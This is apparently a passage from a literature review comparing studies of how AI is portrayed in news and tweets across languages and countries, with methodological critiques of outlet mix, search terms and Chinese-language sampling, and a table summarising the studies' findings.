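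China's English-language outlets, which have many foreign readers, are even less suitable for studying Chinese-language text. Nguyen and Hekman compared American and Chinese news about AI using the *Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post*, an English-language newspaper from Hong Kong. Such a study can support sound conclusions about those two newspapers, but not about Chinese-language text. Reweighting can't fix this, because it needs at least some Chinese-language documents to give more weight to.

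A search vocabulary can have the same bias. Allaham and colleagues took 31 of their 40 search terms from *New York Times* articles and the other nine from reports in a database of AI incidents. A term that an Indian newspaper uses but the *New York Times* doesn't could have entered the list only through those reports.

The mix of outlets also affects comparisons within English. Xian and colleagues found that English-language news about generative AI was mostly neutral to positive. Five Indian outlets supplied about 19% of the articles in their international group, while the *Guardian* and the *Telegraph* supplied 2% each. In their group of local and specialised American outlets, 39% of the articles came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which mainly distribute press releases. Comparing the two groups would therefore partly mean comparing Indian journalism with American press releases.

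Allaham and colleagues name one recent study with a wider reach, in which Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) compared frames and sentiment in news from 12 countries. But news from more countries isn't necessarily in more languages. A more direct test would compare coverage from publishers that print in two languages. For example, the company that owns the *Times of India* also owns the Hindi *Navbharat Times*, and *People's Daily* has an English edition. If a publisher's English and non-English coverage differed in stance during the same months, the English coverage would be a poor substitute for the other, even with the same owner.

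### Where the results agree and conflict

The table compares the main studies. The last column lists what each did to make its comparison fair, such as checking labels in each language, measuring text about other subjects, or using text from only one register.

| Study | Text | Period | Difference from English | Steps toward a fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murayama and colleagues | Tweets in 14 languages | 2020–2023 | On chatbots, French slightly more positive and the other 12 less, relative to ordinary tweets | 50 labels checked per language; other tweets as a baseline; tweets only |
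| Leiter and colleagues | Tweets in 61 languages, translated | 2022–2023 | Japanese, Spanish, French and German slightly less positive | Tweets only |
| Curran and colleagues | Chinese and American press | 2016 | Chinese press more likely to present AlphaGo as non-threatening | News only; same event |
| Zeng and colleagues | Chinese news site and WeChat | 2015–2018 | Not measured; Chinese text strongly positive | No English text |
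| Allaham and colleagues | English-language news in six countries | 2022–2024 | Not measurable | News only; labels checked for all countries together |
| Xian and colleagues | English-language news and press releases | 2018–2023 | Not measurable | None between languages |

The studies agree most clearly that the portrayal of AI varies by subject and is more favorable in texts about business. Leiter and colleagues found that tweets about business were the least likely to be negative. Xian and colleagues found that business articles were the most positive, while articles on regulation and security were neutral to negative. Vergeer's findings on Dutch business newspapers and Piper and Pearman's regional comparison fit the same pattern. The pattern is hard to dismiss because these studies used different texts, methods and languages.

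Both Twitter studies found that English tweets about chatbots were more positive than those in Japanese, Spanish and German. Their agreement is weaker support than two independent studies would provide, because both used tweets about ChatGPT from largely the same weeks, and many of the same tweets must be in both collections. Both also measured the tweets' sentiment rather than their stance toward chatbots.

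Twitter is also a poor guide to a training corpus, which contains mostly web pages. None of these comparisons between languages covers text written after May 2023, so they record reactions to a new product that many people had tried only briefly or only read about. Opinion may have changed since then at different speeds in different languages.

Findings conflict most sharply for Chinese. Chinese articles about AI from 2015 to 2018 were strongly positive, and in 2016 the Chinese press portrayed AlphaGo as less threatening than the American press did. In Piper and Pearman's study, English-language outlets from China were also less negative about AI than North American ones. But Chinese tweets about every kind of AI tool were less positive than ordinary Chinese tweets.

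Differences in method could explain all of this. The Chinese government blocks Twitter on the mainland, so many of the people who tweet in Chinese live in Taiwan, Hong Kong or elsewhere abroad, and those on the mainland have to get around the block. They also had reason to be annoyed about AI tools, because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China. WeChat is censored, and companies and government bodies dominated the discussion of AI there. The years differ, and so do the subjects, which were AI in general or a Go program in one case and a list of mostly American products in the other. The classifier may also have mistaken talk of refunds for hostility.

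It is also possible that Chinese opinion really did become less favourable between 2018 and 2023. To find out, researchers could take Chinese-language web pages from both years, separate mainland sites from Taiwanese ones, and have native readers label each page's stance toward the same proposition. Common Crawl's older snapshots contain the pages they would need.
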